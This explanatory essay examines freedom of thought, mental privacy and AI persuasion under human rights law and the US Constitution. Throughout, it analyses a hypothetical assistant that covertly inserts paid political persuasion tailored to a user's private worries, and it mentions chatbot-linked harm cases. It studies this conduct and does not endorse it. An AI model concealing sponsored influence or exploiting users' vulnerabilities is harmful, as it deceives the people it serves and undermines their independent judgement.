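People must be free not to reveal their thoughts. If the town made residents wear a brain scanner while officials read them the street plan, it would clearly violate this freedom. A company that infers Ruth's view from her chats violates it less clearly, because it has not compelled her to do anything. Article 19 adds some protection against compulsion. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) point out in *The Right to Mental Privacy* that the right to hold opinions is absolute and, on the Human Rights Committee's reading, includes the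 freedom not to express them. So nobody may force Ruth to disclose her opinion of the street plan. A scan that measured only her self-control would probably fall outside this rule, since self-control is not an opinion.

People must also be free from punishment for what they think, including desires, fantasies and intentions they never act on. This protection can apply even when someone has guessed the thought wrongly, as in the case of the residents' panel. Shaheed reports a warning that employers who monitor workers' brain activity might punish them for thinking about joining a union. He also raises concerns that laws against viewing online material that might help a terrorist come close to punishing extremist thought.

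The protection most relevant to Ruth is against impermissible alteration of thought, which can happen through coercion, modification or manipulation. Coercion relies on force or threats, and the Human Rights Committee has also counted restrictions on access to jobs, schooling or medical care as coercion. Modification changes the brain directly, for instance with drugs or electrical stimulation, without the person's free and informed consent. Manipulation works through the person's psychology. Ruth's assistant has not threatened her or touched her brain, so she could complain only of manipulation.

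Finally, states may have a duty to create an environment in which people can think freely. Supporters of this duty point to education, varied media and access to information. In a case against Kyrgyzstan, the Human Rights Committee upheld a man's request for death penalty statistics and described access to state-held information as part of "freedom of thought and expression". On similar grounds, Ruth might demand that the town publish the hours of the drop-off bays. But some of the people Shaheed consulted warned that a government could use this duty as an excuse for propaganda.

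### Four questions about the clinic sentence

Shaheed suggests separating manipulation from acceptable influence by looking at consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. The table applies these factors to the sentence the campaign bought, the same sentence with a label identifying who paid for it, and a leaflet the council delivers to every home.

| | Clinic sentence | Same sentence, labeled as paid | Council leaflet |
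|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ruth consent? | Not to paid persuasion | Perhaps, if she can turn it off | No, but she can throw it away |
| Is the influence concealed? | Yes | Partly, if the label omits why she got it | No |
| Is power unequal? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but opponents can read it and reply |
| Does it cause harm? | Little, since it is true and useful | Little | Little, if it is accurate |

The company might answer that Ruth consented when she accepted its terms of service. Shaheed asks whether consent was free and informed, and Ruth did not know that the company sold influence over its answers. On a similar issue in data protection law, ODIHR quotes a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that users of a dominant social network can validly consent to its use of their data, but that the company must prove they did.

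The test for concealment is whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence, and Ruth had no reason to suspect it. On power, it matters whether the company promotes one side to the exclusion of others, and whether Ruth can change or appeal what it does, but she can't appeal because she doesn't know about the decision.

Harm is the most disputed of the four. Some commentators think it separates manipulation from permissible influence, while others consider it only an aggravating factor. In the view of the second group, an influence that undermines someone's rational decision-making may violate her freedom of thought even if the outcome is good.

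So three of the four answers count against the company. Shaheed does not say how many must do so, and he expects their importance to vary. Unequal power might matter most when software filters what children see, while a complaint about a parent's influence might need proof of harm. This flexibility suits rights that courts weigh against other interests, but it is awkward for an absolute right, because a company or government needs to know in advance what it may never do.

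*Freedom of Thought: Reviving and Protecting a Forgotten Human Right* (Alegre and Shull, 2024) calls on the Human Rights Committee to adopt a fuller test in a new general comment. The test would also consider how many people a practice reaches, how long and intense the exposure is, whether the practice aims to bypass reason, whether it targets weaknesses known from personal data, and whether people can refuse in practice. In Ruth's case, one true sentence is not intense exposure, but the company can send such sentences to millions of people, and it chose this one because of what she had told it about her mother.

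### The trouble with an absolute right

The difficulty goes deeper than the choice of criteria:

1. If freedom of thought is absolute, every interference with it is unlawful, however good the reason.
2. Other people influence our thoughts all the time.
3. If all influence counts as interference, then teaching, advertising and arguing with a friend are unlawful.
4. So either the right covers only a small part of what influences us, or it condemns ordinary life.

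Ligthart gives harder examples: compulsory schooling, forced treatment in prisons and psychiatric hospitals, and the duty of witnesses to tell a court what they remember. An absolute right covering every thought and every interference would forbid all three. Ligthart and Bublitz both want to avoid that and agree that the right needs to be interpreted narrowly, but they disagree about which part of it to narrow.

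Ligthart interprets "thought" narrowly. On his view, the right primarily protects thoughts that have a major impact on how a person lives, such as political, philosophical and scientific convictions. It would not normally protect a thought about which socks to wear. He cites the drafters' reasons for adding the word "thought" and the European Court's repeated statement that Article 9 covers only views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance".

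Bublitz objects that the drafters' examples were never meant to be a complete list. He also argues that the court developed its formula in cases about outward conduct, where it has good reason to be strict, because a qualifying belief may exempt someone from a general duty such as military service, and a state cannot grant such exemptions freely. Private thoughts bring no exemptions, so he argues that they don't need the same test. Ligthart replies that Article 9 protects the manifestation of religion and belief but not of thought, because a different article covers the expression of thought. When the court says its formula applies to freedom of thought, it must therefore mean inner thought. This is a persuasive reading of the court's words, but the court has never applied the formula in a case about inner thought.

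A narrow definition would probably still cover Ruth's opinion of the street plan, which is a political view, but it might not cover her worry about her mother, which the company used to influence that opinion. A law that protected only weighty convictions would be easy to evade unless it also covered influence on those convictions through ordinary feelings.

Bublitz would keep the definition of "thought" broad and ask how serious the interference is. European human rights law already does something similar. The right to private life protects people's bodies and minds in many situations, but a state may limit it for good reasons, so a rough handcuffing may or may not be justified. The ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute, meaning no reason can justify a violation, but it applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. The European Court of Human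 Rights judges severity by factors such as the method, its effects, the setting and the victim's age and health.

Ligthart and van de Pol (2025), in *Freedom of thought: Absolute protection of mental privacy and mental integrity?*, suggest three factors for a similar threshold: the mental effects of an interference and the method that produces them, the victim's vulnerability, and the context. On context, Ligthart and colleagues compare having to disclose emotions and intentions to get a gun license with having to disclose them in a criminal trial, where the person may go to prison rather than lose a license. They also think the content revealed matters, since people have a stronger interest in keeping their politics private than in keeping a memory of a sunset private.

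They leave out the purpose of the treatment, which the European Court does consider in torture cases. If a good purpose could keep an interference below the threshold, judges would be weighing the right against public interests after all. Leaving purpose out does not fully remove this risk, because a judge who thinks a police method is useful could still describe its effects as mild.

Bublitz proposes judging the method of influence by whether it respects the other person as a free, self-controlled thinker or undermines or bypasses her control. He considers a loss of control necessary for a violation but not sufficient. When the assistant mentions the drop-off bays, Ruth can think about them, ask her sister or ignore the remark. She has less control if the assistant waits to mention them until a night when she is exhausted. She would have even less if a future version of her headband stimulated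 her brain to make her agreeable, and this would be close to the center of what the right forbids.

The same test can apply to reading thoughts. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that absolute protection may at least be justified against methods that extract thoughts without the person's consent, expression or conscious control, such as hacking a brain-computer interface. They doubt that most brain scans in criminal justice would meet this description, because the person usually has to cooperate, for instance by doing a task.

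Under these proposals, freedom of thought protects a small core absolutely, and other rights, most importantly privacy, cover less serious cases. Privacy covers much more, including the mere collection of personal data, but a government may limit it by law where necessary and proportionate. On this division, the clinic sentence probably does not violate freedom of thought, since Ruth could still weigh it. Her privacy complaint, about the use of her data, is stronger. Timing the message to her exhaustion comes closer to violating freedom of thought, and doing so every night for months to someone seriously ill would come closer still.

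### Thinking on a screen

A small, strongly protected core needs a boundary, and the skull is not obviously the right one. Suppose Ruth formed a firm view of the street plan only while drafting her letter to the council, as she typed, deleted and asked the assistant for counterarguments. Some writers, including the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones, argue that diaries and internet searches can be part of thinking and deserve the same protection. Shaheed mentions studies of people, some with dementia, who use a phone or social media as a substitute for memory, not necessarily to communicate. He also quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's observation that many thoughts take shape only when people express them.

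Bublitz, by contrast, holds that the absolute protection is mainly for thoughts a person has not manifested through voluntary actions such as speech. Typing a message to a company's software is a voluntary action. Shaheed also expects that absolute protection for such records would cause complications in the justice system. If a search history counted as thought, no judge could order its disclosure, even if a murder suspect had looked up how to poison the victim.

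The wider view is harder to apply to chatbots than to diaries, because chatbots reply. If Ruth's conversation with the assistant is part of her thinking, then every reply intervenes in her thinking, and the law again has to separate help from interference. The law could protect only what Ruth types, but what she types next depends on what the assistant has just told her.

Ruth's notes, searches and chats already have some protection under the right to privacy. The outcome of the dispute would affect whether a government with a very good reason, such as a murder investigation, may ever read them. It would make less difference to a company that already has the chats because she typed them into its product.

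### From states to companies

Human rights treaties bind states, so they do not directly bind the company behind Ruth's assistant. If the town council had paid for the clinic sentence, she could complain that the state itself had interfered. When a private campaign pays, she has to claim under the treaties that the state failed in its own duties. UN treaty bodies hold that states must respect human rights, protect people against violations by others, and take steps to fulfill the rights.

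Protecting freedom of thought could mean outlawing some forms of manipulation and enforcing the ban. Shaheed reports that in 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child called on states to identify and ban digital practices that manipulate or otherwise interfere with children's thinking. The committee mentioned automated systems that can influence children's behavior or emotions. If Ruth's country had no law against what the company did, she could argue that her government had failed to protect her.

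The absolute status of the right would help a person less if she claimed that a state had failed to protect her thoughts from a company. A government can promise never to tamper with her thoughts itself, but it cannot guarantee that no company will. Courts therefore generally ask whether the state took reasonable steps to prevent private abuse, which involves some of the weighing that an absolute right is supposed to exclude.

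Companies also have responsibilities under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Applying these principles, Shaheed recommends that technology companies examine whether their products might violate freedom of thought, including in the hands of third parties, and adopt alternatives that comply better with human rights. He also wants them to tell users how and why they select content, and to let independent researchers assess their systems. A company that followed this advice would have to consider what political campaigns might do with access to its users before selling them that access.

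European governments have expressed concern about the kind of steering in Ruth's case. In a 2019 declaration, the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, the organization behind the European Convention, warned that personalized algorithmic persuasion may significantly affect people's ability to form opinions and decide independently. The declaration is not binding. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, but it binds only states that ratify it and has exceptions for national security.

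In its 2025 brief advising governments, ODIHR largely adopts Shaheed's four attributes, but cautions that treating freedom of thought purely as an inner sanctuary makes it sound passive, when thinking is an activity people carry on with others. ODIHR recommends that governments include the right in human rights impact assessments for all AI-based technologies, both on its own and in connection with privacy and expression. It also wants them to collect data on how AI systems comply with human rights throughout their use.

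Recent UN work has focused on the brain. In April 2025 the Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to draft guidelines for applying existing human rights to neurotechnologies. Such guidelines could cover Ruth's headband, but the request did not extend to inferences from a year of chats. In 2021 Shaheed encouraged the UN to adopt a general comment on freedom of thought as a whole, and ODIHR was still suggesting in 2025 that governments ask for one.

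## Freedom of thought and persuasive speech under the US Constitution

If Ruth's town were in the United States, the international right would be of little use to her in court, because the United States declared when it joined the Covenant in 1992 that people could not enforce the treaty's guarantees directly before American judges. She would have to rely on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, the press and religion. Cheong notes in *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* that the Constitution has no separate clause on freedom of thought.

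### What the justices have said about thought

The Supreme Court has praised freedom of thought for almost ninety years, sometimes in cases about other issues. In *Palko v. Connecticut* (1937), Justice Benjamin Cardozo called freedom of thought and speech "the matrix" of nearly every other freedom. But the case was about whether Connecticut could try a man again for the same killing after the prosecution appealed, and the Court ruled that it could. Cardozo mentioned freedom of thought only as an example of a freedom so basic that the states, and not just the federal government, had to respect it.

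*Jones v. Opelika* (1942) concerned Jehovah's Witnesses who sold religious pamphlets without the license that some cities required of booksellers. They lost five to four. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, wrote that freedom to think is absolute because even a tyrannical government is "powerless to control the inward workings of the mind." The Court changed its position on the license fees a year later, but Murphy's remark never became part of a ruling. The remark is also an odd basis for a legal right, since a mind that nobody can control needs no protection. Cheong quotes it to argue that AI systems now challenge it.

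Freedom of thought helped decide three later cases. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), officers searching a man's house for evidence of illegal betting found three obscene films, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The state argued that it could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. The Court refused to give government "the power to control men's minds" and held that a state may not punish someone merely for having such films at home. Barthold (2026) defends constitutional protection for AI output in *AI + 1A* but concedes that parts of the opinion make *Stanley* look more like a case about privacy in the home. In 1990 the Court declined to extend the ruling to child sexual abuse images.

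New Hampshire prosecuted George Maynard for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the state could not make him display it, because the "right of freedom of thought" includes the right not to speak. This is probably as close as the Court has come to enforcing freedom of thought by name. The ruling would not help Ruth, though, because nobody has made her say anything.

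*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down parts of a federal ban on sexual images that appear to show children but involve no real child. The government argued that the images might encourage abusers. The Court answered that the government may not ban speech merely because it tends to encourage crime, and may not try to control people's private thoughts. The opinion contains the famous line "The right to think is the beginning of freedom." The Court protected the images because their only alleged harm was their effect on people's minds, so a company could also cite the opinion to defend its persuasive assistant.

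### A shield for the company

The winners in those three cases were all resisting a government. The First Amendment does not restrict private companies, so the company behind Ruth's assistant cannot violate it by steering her.

If the town council had bought the clinic sentence, Ruth could at least sue the council. She might still lose, because American governments are allowed to argue for their own policies, and the Supreme Court has never said when secret persuasion by a government would violate a listener's rights. She would have a better argument if the council used her headband to read or alter her thoughts. Cheong discusses the legal scholar Marc Jonathan Blitz's view that such uses of neurotechnology threaten a "freedom of mind" at the core of the First Amendment.

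A legislature could restrict the company, but the restriction would be government action, and the company could challenge it as a violation of free speech. Lawsuits raise the same problem, because a court that orders someone to pay for their speech is using the power of the state. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) traces this rule to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over errors in a newspaper advertisement. Alabama's courts had treated the case as a private dispute to which the First Amendment did not apply, but the Supreme Court disagreed. So although Ruth has no constitutional claim against the company, the company may have a constitutional defense if she sues it on other grounds.

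Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE, describes a recent case in which a family sued Netflix after their daughter killed herself, alleging that the company had used its data on individual users to steer vulnerable children toward a series about a teenager's suicide. The family said their complaint was about the algorithm, not the show. The court rejected this, reasoning that "Without the content, there would be no claim." The company could make the same argument about the clinic sentence.

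### Sorrell and the use of personal data to persuade

The Supreme Court's most relevant decision involved drug company salespeople, who visit doctors to promote drugs. Salespeople can better choose which doctors to visit and which arguments to use if they know what each doctor prescribes. Pharmacies sold prescription records that identified the doctors but not the patients. Firms such as IMS Health turned these records into reports on individual doctors, which drug makers used to plan sales visits.

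A 2007 Vermont law barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The state wanted to protect doctors' privacy and keep salespeople from pushing expensive drugs. The Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3 in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).

The majority objected mainly that the law singled out certain speakers and certain content. Pharmacies could share the same records for almost any purpose except marketing, and the state could use them in its own campaign for cheaper generic drugs, so Vermont had burdened one side of an argument. The Court said that a state may not quiet speech because it finds it "too persuasive," and that doctors who disliked the visits could refuse them. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer considered the law an ordinary regulation of commerce with a modest effect on speech.

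The majority in *Sorrell* saw a strong argument that data is a form of speech, but did not need to settle the question because Vermont's law discriminated by content and speaker in any case. Lawyers still sometimes say that the decision made data a form of speech, and Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* describes the Court as having treated the sale of the records that way.

A law that barred companies from using chat logs to tailor persuasion, but let them use the same logs for research or product design, would look a lot like Vermont's. It would be even harder to defend if it covered the clinic sentence, because it would then restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than sales talk.

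But the opinion also suggests how to write a law that is easier to defend. The Court said Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure of the records only in a few well-justified circumstances, citing the federal medical privacy law as an example. A rule that let the company use Ruth's chats only to provide the service she asked for, regardless of who else wanted them or why, would fit that description better. Oddly, a broad restriction on data may therefore survive a challenge that defeats a narrow one aimed at manipulation.

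Ruth's situation also differs from the doctors' because they knew they were talking to a salesperson, while she thought she was getting an answer about parking. The Court also called the doctors "sophisticated and experienced" consumers. Courts could reasonably treat secret persuasion of the general public differently, but the Supreme Court did not say in *Sorrell* that they should.

### The danger of an official judge of influence

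Free-speech advocates object to laws against illegitimate influence, however they are worded, because officials would have to decide which influences are legitimate, and that would give them power over what people come to think. Barthold compares an AI under government control to the Soviet library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where old books disappear and new ones arrive with rewritten histories. An AI could be rewritten faster, and its users might not notice.

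American case law gives this argument considerable support. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card requesting it, because even that small obstacle interfered too much with the right to read. A government also cannot easily avoid the problem by putting pressure on the supplier. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under a city law that punished sellers for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know what was in it. Sellers facing that risk would stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read.

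Suppose Ruth's council, which wants to close the street, gains the power to punish manipulative AI. It could investigate the shopkeepers' chatbot for playing on people's fear of change and leave the cyclists' chatbot alone. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation that would prevent this. A regulator also couldn't reliably identify manipulation by looking for messages that change many minds, because in the persuasion experiments those messages were often factual arguments. A ban on tailoring arguments to individuals could also prevent conversations like those Costello and colleagues used to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

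The fear of government control has some basis in existing rules. Cheong describes Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values," which would be unconstitutional in the United States because they favor one viewpoint. The digital rights group EFF warns that if chatbot output had no constitutional protection, the US government could ban chatbots that criticize it.

This argument is powerful against a general ban on manipulation, but much weaker against a rule that does not require officials to judge arguments, such as one requiring the company to say who paid for an answer. It also leaves out that the company behind Ruth's assistant could itself rewrite the assistant's answers as quietly as Barthold fears a government would. He could reply that Ruth can switch to a competitor but not to another government. However, she has no reason to switch if she doesn't know the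 answers were rewritten.

### Speech for the sake of thinkers

The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin takes the objection seriously, but her theory of free speech doesn't give every persuader the same protection. In *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), she argues that the law should protect speech because thinkers need it. People can't see into one another's minds, so they need speech to let others know what they think, to learn what others think, and often to work out their own views.

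On Shiffrin's theory, an individual's sincere speech deserves the strongest protection. Business advertising deserves less, since a corporation has no mind and competition pushes it to say what sells, whether or not anyone believes it. In Ruth's town, the campaign's members are thinkers with a sincere view of the street, so the government should not stop them from expressing it. The company that sells secret access to Ruth's worries is not expressing a view. Making it disclose the payment would not interfere with anyone's thinking and would help Ruth think for herself. But the theory would also count against a government that filtered arguments for Ruth's own good, because that would interfere with her thinking.

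Courts have not adopted this theory, and they protect corporations' political speech. They give less protection to commercial speech, mainly advertising. Under the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which Cheong sets out, a government may restrict an advertisement that is misleading or concerns illegal activity. It may restrict other advertising only if the rule directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. The test would probably allow a rule against shopping assistants that conceal their sponsors, as the one in the bookshop experiment did.

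The clinic sentence, however, is political and true. Outside advertising, the First Amendment may protect even a lie. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honors, although the government can still punish fraud and defamation. Courts are more likely to uphold disclosure requirements than bans on speech. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) is best known for freeing corporations to spend on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld a requirement that certain political advertisements identify who is responsible for them. A law requiring a label on the clinic sentence might therefore survive in court, though the label in the bookshop experiment had little effect.

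Other scholars begin with the listener. In a 1991 article, David Strauss argued that the government may not suppress speech for fear that it will persuade people, but that lies and manipulation are different because they interfere with people's ability to decide for themselves. According to Cheong, Strauss proposed asking whether an impartial observer with the available information could still make an autonomous choice. Ruth's choice might pass this test if she could easily find the shopkeepers' arguments, but might fail it if the assistant was her only source.

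### Is a chatbot's output speech?

All of this assumes that what an assistant writes counts as speech, which courts have not settled. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of intimate conversations with it. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech that its users had a right to receive.

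In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage." She also let Garcia pursue claims that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision, which does not bind other judges.

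Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds. Barrett thought that if people decide to remove posts supporting a particular candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their choice. She was less sure about a company that lets a language model decide what counts as hateful. Mintz (2025), a law firm's account of *Garcia*, reports that Conway thought the chatbot's output looked more like the second example.

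The majority in *Moody* also left open whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that simply give users what their behavior suggests they want. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's website, judges have since relied on that question being open in cases brought by the District of Columbia against Meta and by New York against TikTok. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies. Techdirt, which considers the ruling badly wrong, summarizes it in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) as protecting the blocking of speech but not the recommending of it.

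Other courts may treat chatbot output more like ordinary publishing. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the host could not prove the degree of fault that the First Amendment requires when a public figure sues for defamation. The judge did not need to decide whether ChatGPT's output was speech. Tone cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, so a clearer ruling may come soon. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes one of these cases, in which the widow of a man killed at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and disputes OpenAI's free-speech defense.

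Some people argue that the output is not speech because nobody means anything by it. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court in *Garcia* that language models produce text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. EFF replied that human choices do shape the output, and that users have a right to receive it anyway. EFF's second point is more convincing, since in *Lamont* the right to read the propaganda did not depend on whether its foreign senders had rights. Companies could still be liable for protected output. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, notes that a chatbot's false and damaging statements about a real person could still be defamation.

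Dobson Santiago would protect the ideas and information that reach the user, but not the way a company builds its system. For example, a lawnmower without a blade guard is defective regardless of what it communicates. He admits that the distinction is harder to make for a chatbot, because one designed to keep a lonely teenager talking does so through its words. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel, Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC likewise said that some of developers' design choices are expressive but many are not, and that the difficulty is telling them apart.

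Ruth's case falls on both sides of Barrett's distinction. People in the campaign decided to argue for closing the street, which is the kind of human choice Barrett would protect. Software then chose the argument about the clinic over the one about clean air because of the predicted effect on Ruth, and perhaps no person considered that choice. A court might let a state regulate how the software selects the message while protecting the campaign's right to make its case. *Sorrell* is an obstacle to that, because the practices Vermont had tried to stop included using data to decide what to say to each doctor. In Vermont, however, human salespeople delivered the message, and the Supreme Court has not said whether that matters.

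## Mental privacy and laws on brain data

A legislature could restrict what the company may learn about Ruth instead of what the company tells her. Since 2021, Chile and five American states have passed laws on brain data. Supporters of these laws want to protect mental privacy, a person's control over whether others learn the contents of their mind. But someone who works out Ruth's opinion from her shopping also learns what she thinks, and people disagree about whether that invades her mental privacy or is just a good guess.

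### The scanner and the guesser

Suppose the campaign buys two reports on Ruth. Both contain the same true sentence: "Ruth opposes the closure because she is afraid of losing the parking near her mother's clinic." One report comes from a firm that hid a brain scanner, far better than any that exists, in a chair at her hairdresser's. The other comes from an analyst who has never met her and worked from shopping records, which showed a walking frame, a raised toilet seat and a parking ticket bought every Tuesday from the machine outside the clinic.

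Many people would object more strongly to the scanner, with good reason. Ruth can keep purchases from the analyst by paying cash or shopping elsewhere, but she can't stop thinking while being scanned. The scanner would also pick up her other thoughts, including ideas she rejected a moment later, while the analyst can detect only thoughts that led her to do something. People also guess at each other's thoughts all the time. Ruth's sister worked out the same thing over lunch, so if the analyst invaded Ruth's mind by inferring it, her sister did too.

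*Neural Data and Mental Privacy* argues that neural data has unique features that create risks other kinds of technological mind-reading do not, which supports treating brain scanners as a special case. In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste warn that neurotechnology is eroding the boundary between mental activity and data.

The scanner's output is also a guess, however, because a decoder only picks the words most likely to fit a pattern of brain activity. *Neurorights Versus Externalism About Mental Content* asks what harm mind-reading does under different philosophical theories of what thoughts are about. Externalists hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history, so a scan alone could not show that Ruth was thinking of this clinic and not an identical one in another town. The firm would also need to know something about her life, and might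 end up buying the analyst's records.

If Ruth changes her mind in the hairdresser's chair, though, the scanner's report changes at once, while the analyst's stays the same until she starts shopping differently. That delay shrinks as records become more detailed and are updated faster. Ruth's chats, for example, would show a change of mind as soon as she typed it.

Both reports arguably invade her privacy, because the campaign learns the same thing from either one and can exploit her fear just as well. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) calls protecting neural data necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data.

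Anyone who takes this view needs to explain why Ruth's sister is innocent. One explanation comes from contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from. Ruth showed her sister how worried she was. She bought the walking frame to help her mother, and the shop passed a record of the purchase to a political campaign. On this theory, the analyst wrongs Ruth by using the records outside their setting, but a stranger who guesses her opinion after seeing her park does nothing wrong. This seems right, and it means that secretly scanning Ruth is always an invasion, while guessing what she thinks is an invasion only in some circumstances.

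Suppose the analyst confidently but wrongly reports that Ruth supports the plan because she loves cycling. Nobody has learned a secret, so her privacy in the narrow sense is intact. But the shopkeepers might stop inviting her to their meetings, and to correct the mistake she would have to reveal what she really thinks, which human rights law forbids anyone to force her to do.

Some evidence suggests that wrong guesses bother people. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their chats. The participants judged 215 inferences and were more often curious than distressed. They felt uncomfortable mostly when an inference misrepresented them, or when it was accurate but they did not expect the system to infer it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's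 maker using the inferences, but less comfortable with advertisers or other companies' apps using them. People who volunteer their chat histories for a study are probably less private than most, so their curiosity may not be typical.

### Thinking under observation

The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need "intellectual privacy", meaning protection from being watched while they read, think and try out ideas with people they trust. New ideas often start half-formed or embarrassing. People who expect to be watched will stick to safe, conventional ones, so surveillance can limit thought even if nobody uses the records.

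This could happen to Ruth if she learned that the assistant was building a model of her. She might stop asking it for the best arguments for the street plan, in case it classified her as wavering. She would then leave her opinion untested, even though nobody had tried to change it.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jon Penney, which compared traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Views dropped by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the method, and the longer-term trend in views changed from growth to decline. This suggests that people avoided reading lawful material because they feared being watched. But the study measured reading rather than thinking, and someone who fears being taken for a terrorist has a stronger reason to hold back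 than someone whose assistant is guessing how she will vote on a proposal about a street.

There is even less evidence on chatbots. The people in Zaman and Garimella's study seldom expressed political views to ChatGPT, but they may have had other things to ask. Monteiro and colleagues measured how people felt about inferences but did not measure what they stopped typing afterward. Researchers could test Richards's argument by telling a random half of an assistant's users that it predicts their opinions, then comparing which subjects the two groups raise over the following months.

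Telling Ruth that the company is modeling her lets her object or leave, but if he is right, it may also make her more cautious about what she asks. Limits on collecting and using her chats would avoid this problem, as long as she trusted the company to obey them.

### Do people need new rights?

In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights in response to neurotechnology. A right to mental privacy would stop others from collecting or using information from a person's brain without consent. A right to mental integrity would protect against harmful, unauthorized manipulation of brain activity. A right to cognitive liberty would let people decide whether to use neurotechnology and refuse it if others tried to impose it. A right to psychological continuity would protect a person's sense of identity from unwanted alteration.

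Farahany uses "cognitive liberty" as a broader term that includes mental privacy and freedom of thought. According to *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, her version would protect people's memories and automatic mental processes and guard against interference and manipulation.

The hidden scanner would violate Ruth's mental privacy under any definition. If her headband secretly stimulated her brain and harmed her, it would violate her mental integrity. But she simply read the clinic sentence, which would not violate mental integrity as Ienca and Andorno define it, because nobody manipulated her brain activity directly. Farahany's broader right could cover the sentence, but applying it would then require a way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

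Bublitz, who wants courts to take freedom of thought seriously, is a leading critic of these "neurorights". In a 2022 article he argued that many of the proposals duplicate existing rights. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, already protects mental integrity. He also rejected the idea that the brain is special enough to need its own human rights, since people can influence or expose a mind in many other ways.

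New rights could leave people with less protection. A court might take the campaign for a right to mental privacy as evidence that existing law does not cover the mind. The new right might also be weaker. If a government forced Ruth into a scanner, it would violate her freedom of thought whatever the reason, but a right modeled on ordinary privacy could permit the scan if the crime being investigated were serious enough. Digital Watch's *Main Topic 2* reports that the legal researcher Petra Zandonella said at a 2025 panel on neurotechnology that the European Convention's privacy rights were already broad enough and that a new one could create legal uncertainty.

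When critics say neurorights duplicate existing rights, supporters can fairly reply that a right nobody enforces is not much use. *Integrating Mental Privacy Within Data Protection Laws* (2024) argues that current privacy law often fails to protect mental privacy precisely enough, and that legislatures should write rules for neural information as they have for genetic information. Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* accepts that privacy can give way to collective interests, and argues that the law should therefore protect thought itself.

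The comparison with genetics shows that legislators can write specific rules without declaring a new human right. But such rules are harder to write for neural data, because a laboratory can tell whether a file contains someone's DNA sequence but has no similar test for whether a file reveals someone's thoughts.

### Chile and the senator's headset

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity, and information derived from it, in its constitution. Guido Girardi, a physician and senator who had promoted the change, later bought a wireless EEG headset from Emotiv, a San Francisco company, and took the company to court.

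*Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), an essay in The Transmitter by José Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief supporting Girardi, describes the case. Users could get their own recordings only by buying a "Pro" license. Girardi chose the free license, so his recordings stayed in Emotiv's cloud and would remain there even if he deleted his account. The privacy policy he had accepted let Emotiv keep the data and share it with third parties for purposes he had never specifically approved. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated his constitutional rights, and the company had to delete his data.

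Muñoz calls this the first ruling of its kind by any court. It shows that a person can win a case about brain data without proving that anyone decoded a thought or used the data to harm him. The ruling is weaker evidence that Chile needed a constitutional amendment, because keeping former customers' data and reusing it without specific consent is a familiar problem in data protection law. European customers already have a right to demand deletion in many such cases.

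If Ruth lived in Chile, she could use this precedent against the company that makes her headband. It would help her much less against the company that makes her assistant, because the amendment's special protection covers brain activity and information derived from it, not typed chats.

### UNESCO's recommendation

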